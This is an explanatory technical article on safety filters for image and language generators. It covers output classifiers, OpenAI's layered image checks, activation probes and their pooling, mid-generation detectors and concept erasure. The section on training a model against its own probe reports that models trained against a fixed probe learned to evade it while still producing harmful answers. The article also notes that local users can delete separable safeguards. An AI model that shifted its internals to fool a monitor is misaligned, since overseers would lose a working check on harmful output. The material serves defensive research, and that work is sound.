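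After Stable Diffusion has finished a picture, the checker computes the picture's embedding v and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each of which stands for a forbidden concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) ÷ (|v| × |c|)

Every concept k has its own threshold τₖ, and the score for that concept is

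scoreₖ = cos(v, cₖ) − τₖ + a

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the software replaces the picture with a black one. The term a is normally zero. Before scoring the 17 concepts, the checker compares the picture with another set of vectors labelled "special care". A match sets a to 0.01, which makes all the later comparisons slightly stricter but does not itself black out the picture. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The picture normally passes, with a score of −0.005. After a special-care match, its score is 0.005, so the software blacks it out.

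This method takes very little computation and needs no training set of pornographic pictures. But somebody still had to choose the concepts and set a threshold for each by hand, and Boykis remarks that 17 concepts is a very short list for content moderation. The method is much like a keyword filter, except that it compares its list with the picture instead of the prompt.

The classifier is less transparent than a keyword filter. The code contains the 17 concepts only as vectors, without names, so Boykis could not tell which concept the dolphins had resembled. Other researchers worked backwards from the vectors and found that they stood for sexual terms. A picture of a mutilated body would therefore pass unless it resembled one of those concepts.

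Being separate from the generator is also a disadvantage, because people who run the model on their own computers can choose not to use the classifier. Boykis notes that people who downloaded Stable Diffusion to run on their own hardware got a model with no safety filter. An output classifier works well for a hosted service, where every picture is checked before the user receives it.

NudeNet, a common choice in open-source moderation, includes models that classify a whole picture for nudity and others that locate and label body parts, so an operator can choose to allow some, such as bare feet. The LAION classifier, from the group that assembled the LAION-5B collection of web images, is a small model that turns a picture's CLIP embedding into an NSFW score. It was built to filter billions of training images. Q16 covers a broader range of inappropriate content. Its developers started with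 pictures that people had rated for how moral the content seemed. They used these to adjust two CLIP text embeddings, one for inappropriate content and one for everything else, until most pictures were closer to the correct embedding.

*InGuard* points out that these classifiers have different target labels, so nobody should assume they cover gore or copyrighted characters without testing or adapting them. They may also need adapting to generated images if they were trained on photographs.

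A nudity score cannot detect copyrighted characters such as Piglet. A provider that wants to catch them in finished pictures has to train a classifier to recognise them and decide how much resemblance is too much. The test prompts in *InGuard* include a round blue robot animal that looks like the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon. The paper's policy forbids Doraemon himself but allows the lookalike.

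New abilities in the generator can also create harms that no existing image classifier was trained to detect. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can draw detailed infographics with legible text. A bioweapons expert examined some of its infographics about dangerous substances at OpenAI's request and judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. A detector of nudity or blood would not flag such pictures. OpenAI wrote a version of its biology policy for images, applied it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs, and tested the classifier on 772 pictures of this kind. It describes the results as comparable to those of its text safeguards but gives no numbers.

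Published evaluations are even rarer for classifiers that detect uncatalogued images of child sexual abuse, one of the most important uses of image classifiers. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers for this task. They welcomed OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to release such a classifier and details of its evaluation. OpenAI's model card (2026) has separate sections on offline tests, performance in live use and differences between demographic groups. Platforms need that kind of information to choose a sensible threshold, and the makers of the earlier classifiers had been slow to provide it.

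### What a late check costs

When an output classifier blocks an image, the provider has already paid to generate it. *InGuard* lists this among the main faults of these classifiers.

The compute wasted on blocked pictures depends on how often the classifier blocks one. If it blocks 0.5% of pictures, and every picture takes the same compute to generate, the provider wastes 0.5% of its generation compute. A service whose users constantly request forbidden pictures would waste far more. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so blocking 0.5% of them would mean discarding 20 million pictures a week. On ordinary traffic, though, running the classifier probably takes more compute than generating the discarded pictures, because it has to examine every picture. The 23.7% of extra compute that Anthropic's first classifiers added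 came from running the classifiers.

### What OpenAI's layers catch

For both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI screened the request first, then used a "safety reasoning model" to check the inputs and the finished picture. For Images 2.0, OpenAI also measured how much the prompt check and the picture check each contributed.

OpenAI generated pictures from its adversarial prompts and used the consensus of ten judgements from an automated grader to decide which ones broke its rules. It then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. The table gives the results for both modes, with the overlaps calculated from OpenAI's totals.

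| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the picture check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the picture check caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check caught 77.2%, which supports the view that the output is better to judge than the prompt. But the prompt check caught 60 forbidden pictures that the picture check missed, and together they caught 96.1%, so the results don't support judging the output alone.

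The two checks also fail on largely different pictures. If their misses in instant mode were independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both, and 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58.

The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, where it caught only 47.8% of the forbidden pictures. The picture check's catch rate also fell, but by much less, to 76.9%. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so the forbidden pictures that remain probably come more often from prompts that look innocent. A model that plans and searches before drawing also adds material that was never in the prompt. If image generators continue in this direction, the prompt will become less useful for predicting the picture, and providers will have to rely more on the output check.

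Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images than instant mode, but its safeguards missed a larger share of them. As a result, 0.8% of the adversarial prompts in thinking mode would have shown the user a forbidden image, compared with 0.9% in instant mode.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 gives results by type of content rather than by layer. (Images 2.6 followed in November.) The next table covers GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column divides the forbidden pictures shown by the total of blocked and shown. This is a minimum for the share of forbidden pictures that got through, because some blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

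| Type of content | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Minimum share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

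Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a safe picture, and the checks stopped almost all the rest. With political prompts, the generator usually produced something acceptable without needing the checks. The checks were weakest on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where they missed more than a fifth of what they should have stopped. Nudity is visible in a picture, but whether a picture of a document or a piece of equipment helps someone commit a crime depends on facts outside it.

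These samples are small. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with seven forbidden pictures shown in a test of 245 prompts, and those for sexual content with one in a test of 193. The gap between the two categories is still too wide to attribute to chance. Sunburst showed forbidden pictures for 1.09% of prompts and its sister model Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for the previous generator, Images 2.0, but OpenAI found none of the differences from Images 2.0 statistically significant. The April card reports a rate of 0.9% for Images 2.0 rather than 1.64%, so the figures in the two cards aren't directly comparable.

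OpenAI's April card described the safety reasoning model as trained to reason about content policies, and the September card added "prompt intent". The September card also lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts, meant to detect malicious edits. Anthropic had already made a similar change for text with the exchange classifier. The inputs matter because a realistic picture of two people kissing may be harmless if both are invented but abusive if one is a classmate whose photograph the user uploaded, and the finished picture looks the same either way.

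Neither card gives a figure for over-refusal, the blocking of requests that should have gone through. OpenAI tracked over-refusal alongside unsafe output for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, so it can measure it. The omission matters because OpenAI's main measure for Images 2.0 counts a picture as a safe output if it broke no rule or if the safeguards caught it. A system that blocked every picture would score 100%, and a much more restrictive system than OpenAI's could also score 99.1%.

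User complaints are a poor measure of how often a classifier is wrong. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that the API's output check rejects pictures that ChatGPT produces without trouble. The error message for one rejected request, for six pictures, gives the stage ("output") and the category ("sexual"), which is more information than Boykis got about the dolphins. It doesn't include the pictures, so the developer can't check whether the classifier was right. At 4 billion images a week, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 4 million wrongly blocked pictures a week.

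## Reading the generator's internal states

A separate classifier has to start from the raw text, even though the generator already processes the same text to answer. Suppose a user who has been discussing pesticides asks, "How would I make it stronger?" To reply usefully, the language model has to use the earlier conversation to determine what "it" refers to, and its activations represent that information. Proponents of internal-feature monitors argue that a provider should train a small detector on those activations instead of running a second model to repeat the work. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service.

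The argument also applies to disguised requests. An attacker can word a request so obscurely that a small classifier misses its meaning, but the generator has to interpret it correctly for the answer to be useful. If it does, its activations should contain some trace of that meaning. Whether a detector finds the trace depends on how its makers train it and combine its scores.

### From activations to a score

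A linear probe takes the activations of one token at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = w · x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of harm. A real list has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with three. If x = (0.5, 2, −1), w = (1, 1.5, −0.5) and b = −2, then s = 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 2, and p is 0.88.

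To find w and b, developers run labelled prompts through the generator and save the activations. Without changing the generator, they then adjust w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one.

This gives a score for every token, but the provider needs one score for the whole prompt. Some probes use only the last token, because its activations can draw on everything before it. Others pool the scores of all the tokens, and the simplest way to do that is to average them:

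s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

Averaging token scores fails when the harmful part of a prompt is short relative to the rest. Suppose someone pastes in 1,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −2, and a ten-token request for a way into a hospital's network, with each token scoring +6. The average is −1.92, which gives a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the code alone. If only ten tokens of code surrounded the same request, the average would be +2 and the probability 0.88.

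Kramár and colleagues found that using long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results, so they trained on short prompts and looked for better ways to pool the scores.

One way is a moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight. At each token the probe computes

mⱼ = ½·sⱼ + ½·mⱼ₋₁

and the prompt's score is the highest value that m reaches. Harmless text earlier in the prompt soon stops mattering, because its weight halves with every new token.

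An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network to get yⱼ, then computes

aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

s = Σⱼ aⱼ·(v · yⱼ)

The learned vector v scores each token, as w did before, and q determines how much weight the token gets. A probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed, has no attention weights when it runs. Each head h contributes only its highest-scoring token:

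s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The last method averages every run of, say, ten tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues combined these rolling windows with attention, so that some tokens within a window count for more than others.

The table compares the methods on the toy prompt, on the same request among 100,000 tokens of code, and on harmless code in which one stray token scores +6. Each probe has one head. In the attention rows, q · y is 5 for high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest, so a high-scoring token gets about 148 times the weight of a lower-scoring one.

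| Pooling method | Ten high tokens among 1,000 | Ten high tokens among 100,000 | One stray token among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Attention | +2.78 | −1.88 | −0.97 |
| Highest moving average | +5.99 | +5.99 | +2.00 |
| MultiMax | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Highest rolling mean, equal weights | +6.00 | +6.00 | −1.20 |
| Highest rolling mean, attention weights | +6.00 | +6.00 | +5.54 |

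Attention rescues the score at 1,000 tokens but not at 100,000, because enough low-scoring tokens can outweigh the ten that matter. MultiMax works at any length, but a single stray token can trigger it. Rolling windows with equal weights handle all three prompts, though they would dilute a harmful passage much shorter than the window. (A real probe would learn different scores under each method, so the table shows tendencies and not error rates.)

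In Kramár and colleagues' tests, MultiMax worked better than averaging on long prompts, while attention probes raised too many false alarms on them. Besides a suitable pooling method, probes needed varied training data to work on other unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

### Scoring a response as it arrives

A probe that runs throughout a response also has a problem with its training labels, which cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one might both begin with the same three paragraphs on the history of chemistry. With an ordinary loss, training raises the opening's score in the harmful exchange and lowers it in the harmless one. If the two cases are equally common, the probe ends up giving the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

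Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

They then weighted the loss at each position by a softmax of the smoothed scores. BCE is the cross-entropy loss from before, y is the label of the exchange and σ turns a score into a probability:

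loss = Σₜ gₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

gₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

Suppose a harmful exchange has 50 positions of harmless history with a smoothed score of −4, followed by 50 harmful positions at +3. Every position is labeled "harmful", so the loss is 4.02 at each history position and 0.05 at each harmful one. If the losses were averaged equally, almost all of the total would come from the history, and training would push the history's scores up. Softmax weighting gives the history less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless with almost no penalty.

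In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe gives one passage a high score, that passage gets most of the weight and its loss is large. This suits a streaming system, in which one mistaken flag cuts off the rest of the answer. Weighting each position by how far its score is from zero, in either direction, would not work, because an opening that the probe scored as clearly harmless would also get a large weight.

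When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the training data came from the people who wrote these exchanges. They set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting. Adding either one reduced the success rate, and adding both reduced it most.

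Attacks succeeded roughly 1.4% of the time against a probe that read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers at once, and more often against probes that read fewer layers. Reading every layer takes little computation, only a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token.

The real attack success rate could be higher than 1.4%, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if a user would already have received part of a harmful answer.

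### Adding an instruction before reading the activations

A model's activations depend on what it has to do with a text as well as on the text itself. A prompted probe adds an instruction to the passage, such as a question about whether it contains violence, and reads the activations at the end of the instruction. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on passages that experts had labelled for violence and harassment. Prompted probes needed fewer training examples than ordinary probes and generalised better, for example from English to other languages.

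The gain could have come from naming the harm, from asking for a decision or simply from adding text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, separated these possibilities with a series of instructions that each added one element. They tested three open-weight models on 13 sets of prompts, nine of which contained attacks. Each time, they trained the probe on all the sets but one and tested it on the remaining set.

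Their measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing would score 50 points and a perfect detector 100. The table shows the average change in AUC compared with adding nothing.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
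| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a yes-or-no type of decision | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining what the letters meant, worked about as well on Llama and Gemma as asking whether it was malicious. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify produces most of the gain, whatever the criterion. Two results fit this conclusion less well. Classifying by length made the Llama probe worse, and on Gemma even the fact about the ocean helped a little. The Qwen probe was already close to the maximum, so it had little to gain.

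When the false positive rate was fixed at 1%, naming the real classes did help: it caught more attacks than the meaningless labels did. Providers have to keep false alarms low, so they still have a reason to name the real classes.

The gains carried over to probes that pool many tokens, including attention and MultiMax, although the best instruction differed between probes. Running the instruction also takes little compute. The software adds 29 tokens after the user's message, reads the activations and then deletes the stored results for those tokens, so they don't change the answer.

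### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe's weights are hard to interpret, because one activation can contribute to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It has an encoder that turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder that rebuilds h from z:

z = f(W·h + c)

The function f sets small values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few non-zero entries, in the hope that each entry, called a feature, will represent one recognisable concept. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on a typical token.

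The detector built from these features was a linear classifier. Its inputs were the highest values that about 1,000 features reached anywhere in the passage, chosen because their averages differed most between harmful and harmless examples. When no compute was available for an added instruction, this detector worked better than a probe on raw activations.

Later results are less favourable to autoencoder probes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained both kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. On prompt sets left out of training, the raw probe had an AUC of 91.2 and the autoencoder probe 83.8. The raw probe read a later layer, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because raw probes at the two layers were about equally accurate. Fomin also cites an earlier comparison across 113 tasks in which autoencoder probes did worse in 98% of settings.

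Some of the disagreement probably comes from pooling. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that the autoencoder's advantage in that earlier comparison shrank once the raw probes could pool tokens with attention. According to the survey, pooling can't explain all of the disagreement, because the studies also used different features, classifiers and baselines.

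Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding out what a probe has learned. Many of Fomin's 18 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Email formatting, for instance, was a good sign that a prompt came from a harmless collection of company emails.

To find such shortcuts, Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and checked whether each feature kept its weight. For feature j,

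rⱼ = minᵢ (weight of j without dataset i ÷ weight of j with all datasets)

The value is near 1 if the feature's weight didn't depend on any one dataset, and near zero or below if it did. By this test, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. A developer can discount those features when explaining why the probe flagged a prompt. Doing so changed the order of the top 20 features in about 98% of Fomin's cases, which suggests that explanations without this check would often be misleading.

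### Stopping a picture before it is finished

One reason to monitor an image generator's internal states is to save time. A monitor that detects gore in a half-finished picture can stop the generator before it completes the remaining steps.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, read the current latent, with all its noise. Turning a latent into a picture with the generator's own decoder is slow, so they trained a linear substitute:

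x̂ = W·z + b

A linear decoder converts the latent z into x̂, a blurry picture of 128 by 128 pixels. In tests, this cut the conversion time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. A filter then removes fine detail, which contains much of the noise, and an image classifier scores what is left. Each generator needs its own linear decoder because latents differ in shape, but all generators share the classifier. An operator can therefore add a new generator without labelling any of its pictures.

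The classifier began its training on nearly finished pictures and moved gradually to noisier ones. Yang and colleagues report its accuracy at step 20 of 50, when stopping would save 60% of the steps. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FlowGuard's F1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 on the five generators used in training and from 0.74 to 0.88 on four others. Its false alarm rates look high for a public service. The published precision, recall and test sizes imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and more than a quarter of those from Qwen-Image.

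Yang and colleagues say that FlowGuard beats existing detectors by more than 30% in F1, but they ran those detectors on the same noisy pictures from step 20, and one of them flagged every picture. The comparison shows that ordinary image checkers don't work on half-finished pictures, which they weren't built for, but it doesn't show that FlowGuard matches a checker run on the finished picture. FlowGuard's own F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the last, so stopping early makes it substantially less accurate.

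*InGuard* makes the fairer comparison. Its detector reads an estimate of the finished latent, which is calculated from the generator's predicted velocity and contains less noise than the current latent. The detector doesn't convert this estimate into a picture. Because latents are very different from photographs as input to a vision network, the Alibaba team first trained the detector on encoded photographs to reproduce the features that an ordinary network computes from the originals. They then trained it on labelled latents of pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

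For comparison, the team trained the same type of network on finished pictures. The table shows how the two did on five generators.

| Generator | Steps run before the check | F1 points below the final check | False alarms, mid-generation | False alarms, finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 0.26 | 9.40% | 8.77% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 | 0.83 | 7.15% | 6.86% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 | 0.90 | 5.47% | 3.98% |
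| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5 of 10 | 0.38 | 6.70% | 5.71% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 | 1.71 | 7.82% | 7.30% |

The mid-generation detector performed almost as well as the final check, with slightly more false alarms on every generator, but it skipped 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps for each picture it blocked. Because only blocked pictures save compute, a service that blocks 0.5% of its pictures would save only about 0.25% of its denoising compute.

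The complete InGuard system did much better on false alarms. It disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, by blocking them or noticeably changing the picture. A conventional pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture, disturbed 9.3% to 10.6%. Between 97.9% and 98.8% of requests to InGuard ended safely, about the same as with the conventional pair. (These figures leave out requests with a risky prompt that happened to produce a safe picture, which probably explains how the whole system can have a lower rate than its own detector.)

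The mid-generation detector can't explain the improvement, since it raised more false alarms than the final check. InGuard's handling of prompts is a more likely explanation. Its prompt classifier averages the embeddings from the generator's text encoder and feeds them to a small network. This classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for the better of two separate text classifiers. However, most of the encoders it read had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while that separate classifier had 282 million, so the advantage may come from using a larger language model rather than from being inside the generator.

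InGuard blocks only the prompts it rates most dangerous. For other risky prompts, it finds the words most closely tied to a forbidden concept and removes that concept's direction from their embeddings, so the user still gets a picture. Depending on the generator, this made safe 30% to 68% of the pictures that would otherwise have been unsafe, and left the rest for the mid-generation detector to catch.

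### Training a model against its own monitor

A developer with a good probe may be tempted to use it for training as well, by penalising the model whenever the probe's score is high. Critics call this "the most forbidden technique". The training might make the model behave better, but the model might instead keep giving harmful answers while its activations shift to where the probe no longer responds, leaving the developer without a working monitor.

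*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a direct test. The researchers used two language models that complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusals, and Mistral 7B, whose makers had not built in any moderation. At each training step, the model wrote responses and a probe gave every token a score z, with positive values meaning harmful. The training penalty for each token was

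max(0, 1 + z)

which falls to zero only when the probe scores the token as clearly harmless. A second penalty discouraged the model from changing how it answered ordinary requests.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the models learned to evade it. The penalty fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, using the changed model's activations on the same labelled examples, harmful answers became much less common. The method also improved Qwen3-14B's honesty, measured by a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

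The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models to test whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. The new probes had AUCs of 85 to 90 for harmfulness, compared with 88 and 89 on the original models, and 98 to 99 for dishonesty, compared with 99. Newly trained linear probes could therefore still detect both properties, even after training that favored hiding them.

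The models' behaviour improved, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. Many other answers were garbled, especially Mistral's. A probe penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify a good answer, so developers would probably still need ordinary refusal training.

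The study used small models with light additional training, and none of its attacks targeted the probes. Longer training of a larger model could give different results. The fixed-probe results are already a warning for deployed systems, because if a provider trained a model against its monitor and kept using the old version, the monitor would give low scores to a model that still produced harmful answers. The provider would need to fit a new probe on labelled examples and test it before relying on it.

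## Removing a concept from the model instead of filtering it

People who run an image model on their own computers can delete any safeguard that is separate from the model, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that developers should change the weights so that the model can't draw the forbidden concept. Such a model wouldn't need a filter, and its developers could release it to anyone.

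One way to remove a concept from a model is to keep pictures of it out of the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) note in *eval-unlearn* that retraining on curated data often fails because models can combine things they have learned separately. Concept erasure edits the finished model instead. Gandikota and colleagues' edit took 1,000 small training steps and reduced the count to 134.

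Erasure can also help users who didn't ask for forbidden content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, with over 75% for Japan. An output classifier would block most of the pictures for Japan and leave the user with nothing, whereas a model that avoids nudity can return a picture of a clothed person.

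### Steering away from a concept at each step

Stable Diffusion's prediction at each denoising step is an estimate of the noise in the latent. To make the picture fit the prompt more closely, the software asks for two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. This is classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s·(ε(z, p) − ε(z))

Here z is the current latent, p is the prompt, ε(z) is the noise predicted without the prompt, and ε(z, p) is the noise predicted with it. The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, and the guidance scale s, often 7.5, sets how strongly the prediction is pushed in that direction.

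The same arithmetic can push a picture away from something. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, made with a text S that lists unwanted content such as "violence", "nudity" and "blood":

ε̄ = ε(z) + s·(ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ)

γ = μ·(ε(z, S) − ε(z))

The safety term γ is the contribution of the unwanted content. The weight μ limits the correction to the parts of the latent where the prompt is leading towards that content. For each number in the latent,

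μ = min(1, |k·(ε(z, p) − ε(z, S))|) if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

where k sets the strength of the correction and λ is a threshold. (The published formula has max in place of min, but the text beside it describes a cap.)

If ε(z) = 0.1 and ε(z, p) = 0.3 for one number in the latent, ordinary guidance with s = 7.5 gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6. The method's medium setting uses k = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.4, the difference is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so μ reaches its cap of 1 and γ is 0.3. The result is then 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.65, which has the opposite sign. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.05, the difference is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is above the threshold λ, so μ is 0 and the result stays at 1.6.

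The full method also skips the first few steps, so that the picture's composition can form, and adds momentum to corrections that keep pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues tested four strengths on I2P, their set of 4,703 prompts collected from real users. Detectors flagged 39% of the unguarded model's pictures as inappropriate, 29% at the weakest setting, 19% at medium, 13% at strong and 9% at maximum. The detectors' false positive rate was also about 9%, so many of the pictures flagged at maximum strength may have been harmless. The weak setting could remove splashes of blood but not severe injuries. With nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger ones something more like a dress.

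Picture quality fell slightly by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. FID (lower is better) rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the maximum setting. Still, at every setting, more than 60% of the people who compared the pictures judged the guided ones at least as good. Kim and colleagues also found the method less sensitive to dialect than the text filters they tested.

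However, Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't change the model's weights. A person who runs the model at home can remove the safety guidance term γ from the code as easily as the safety checker, so the method has the same weakness as a filter when the weights are open.

### Training the model to turn away

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Gandikota and colleagues' method, builds the steering into the weights. It starts from the distribution that the new model should have, in which a picture x becomes less probable the more it looks like the concept c:

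P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) ÷ P_old(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and differentiating gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η·(∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x))

Each gradient points towards more probable pictures. A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate these gradients, up to a scaling factor, so the same combination of predictions can serve as a training target:

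target = ε_old(z, t) − η·(ε_old(z, c, t) − ε_old(z, t))

The letter t stands for the denoising step. The bracket is again the contribution of the concept, as in classifier-free guidance, but with a minus sign in front. Fine-tuning then reduces the squared difference

‖ε_new(z, c, t) − target‖²

After training, a prompt that names the concept steers the model away from it. Training requires no images of the concept, because the model being trained generates partly denoised latents from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the two predictions used to compute the training target.

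The results depend on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. This makes it suitable for removing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more widely, which makes it suitable for removing nudity, because a prompt can lead to nudity without mentioning it.

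Thirteen people rated how likely pictures were to be by a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. The artists' real work scored 3.85 and the original model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine work by similar artists. Imitations from the model edited with ESD-x scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

Stronger erasure removed more nudity but also did more damage to other images. With η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to autoregressive image models and reports a similar tradeoff.

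Some concepts were also hard to remove. When Gandikota and colleagues tried to erase "church", the model often left out the crosses but still drew the rest of the building. The share of its pictures that a classifier recognised as churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%.

### Editing the link between words and pictures

A developer can also change the cross-attention weights directly, without training. *TRACE* (2025) explains that two matrices in each cross-attention layer determine how words influence the picture. One turns each word's embedding into a key, which affects how much weight the word gets in each part of the picture. The other turns the embedding into a value, which contains the information the word adds there.

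Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces the unwanted concept's output with that of another concept, such as "dog" for "Snoopy", while holding a list of other concepts steady. In simplified form, it looks for the matrix W that minimises

‖W·c − W_old·a‖² + Σₖ ‖W·k − W_old·k‖²

The first term makes the unwanted concept c produce what the replacement a used to produce. The second term penalises changes to each concept k the developer wants to keep. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so a computer can solve it in one step.

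Another kind of edit subtracts the concept from the values. If d is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction, the new value is

v′ = v − (v·d)·d

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) object in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that d mixes what is unique to the target concept with what it shares with other concepts. Subtracting "Snoopy" might remove some of what the model needs to draw any dog. Their method uses a small set of concepts to keep and adjusts d to protect what those concepts share with the target.

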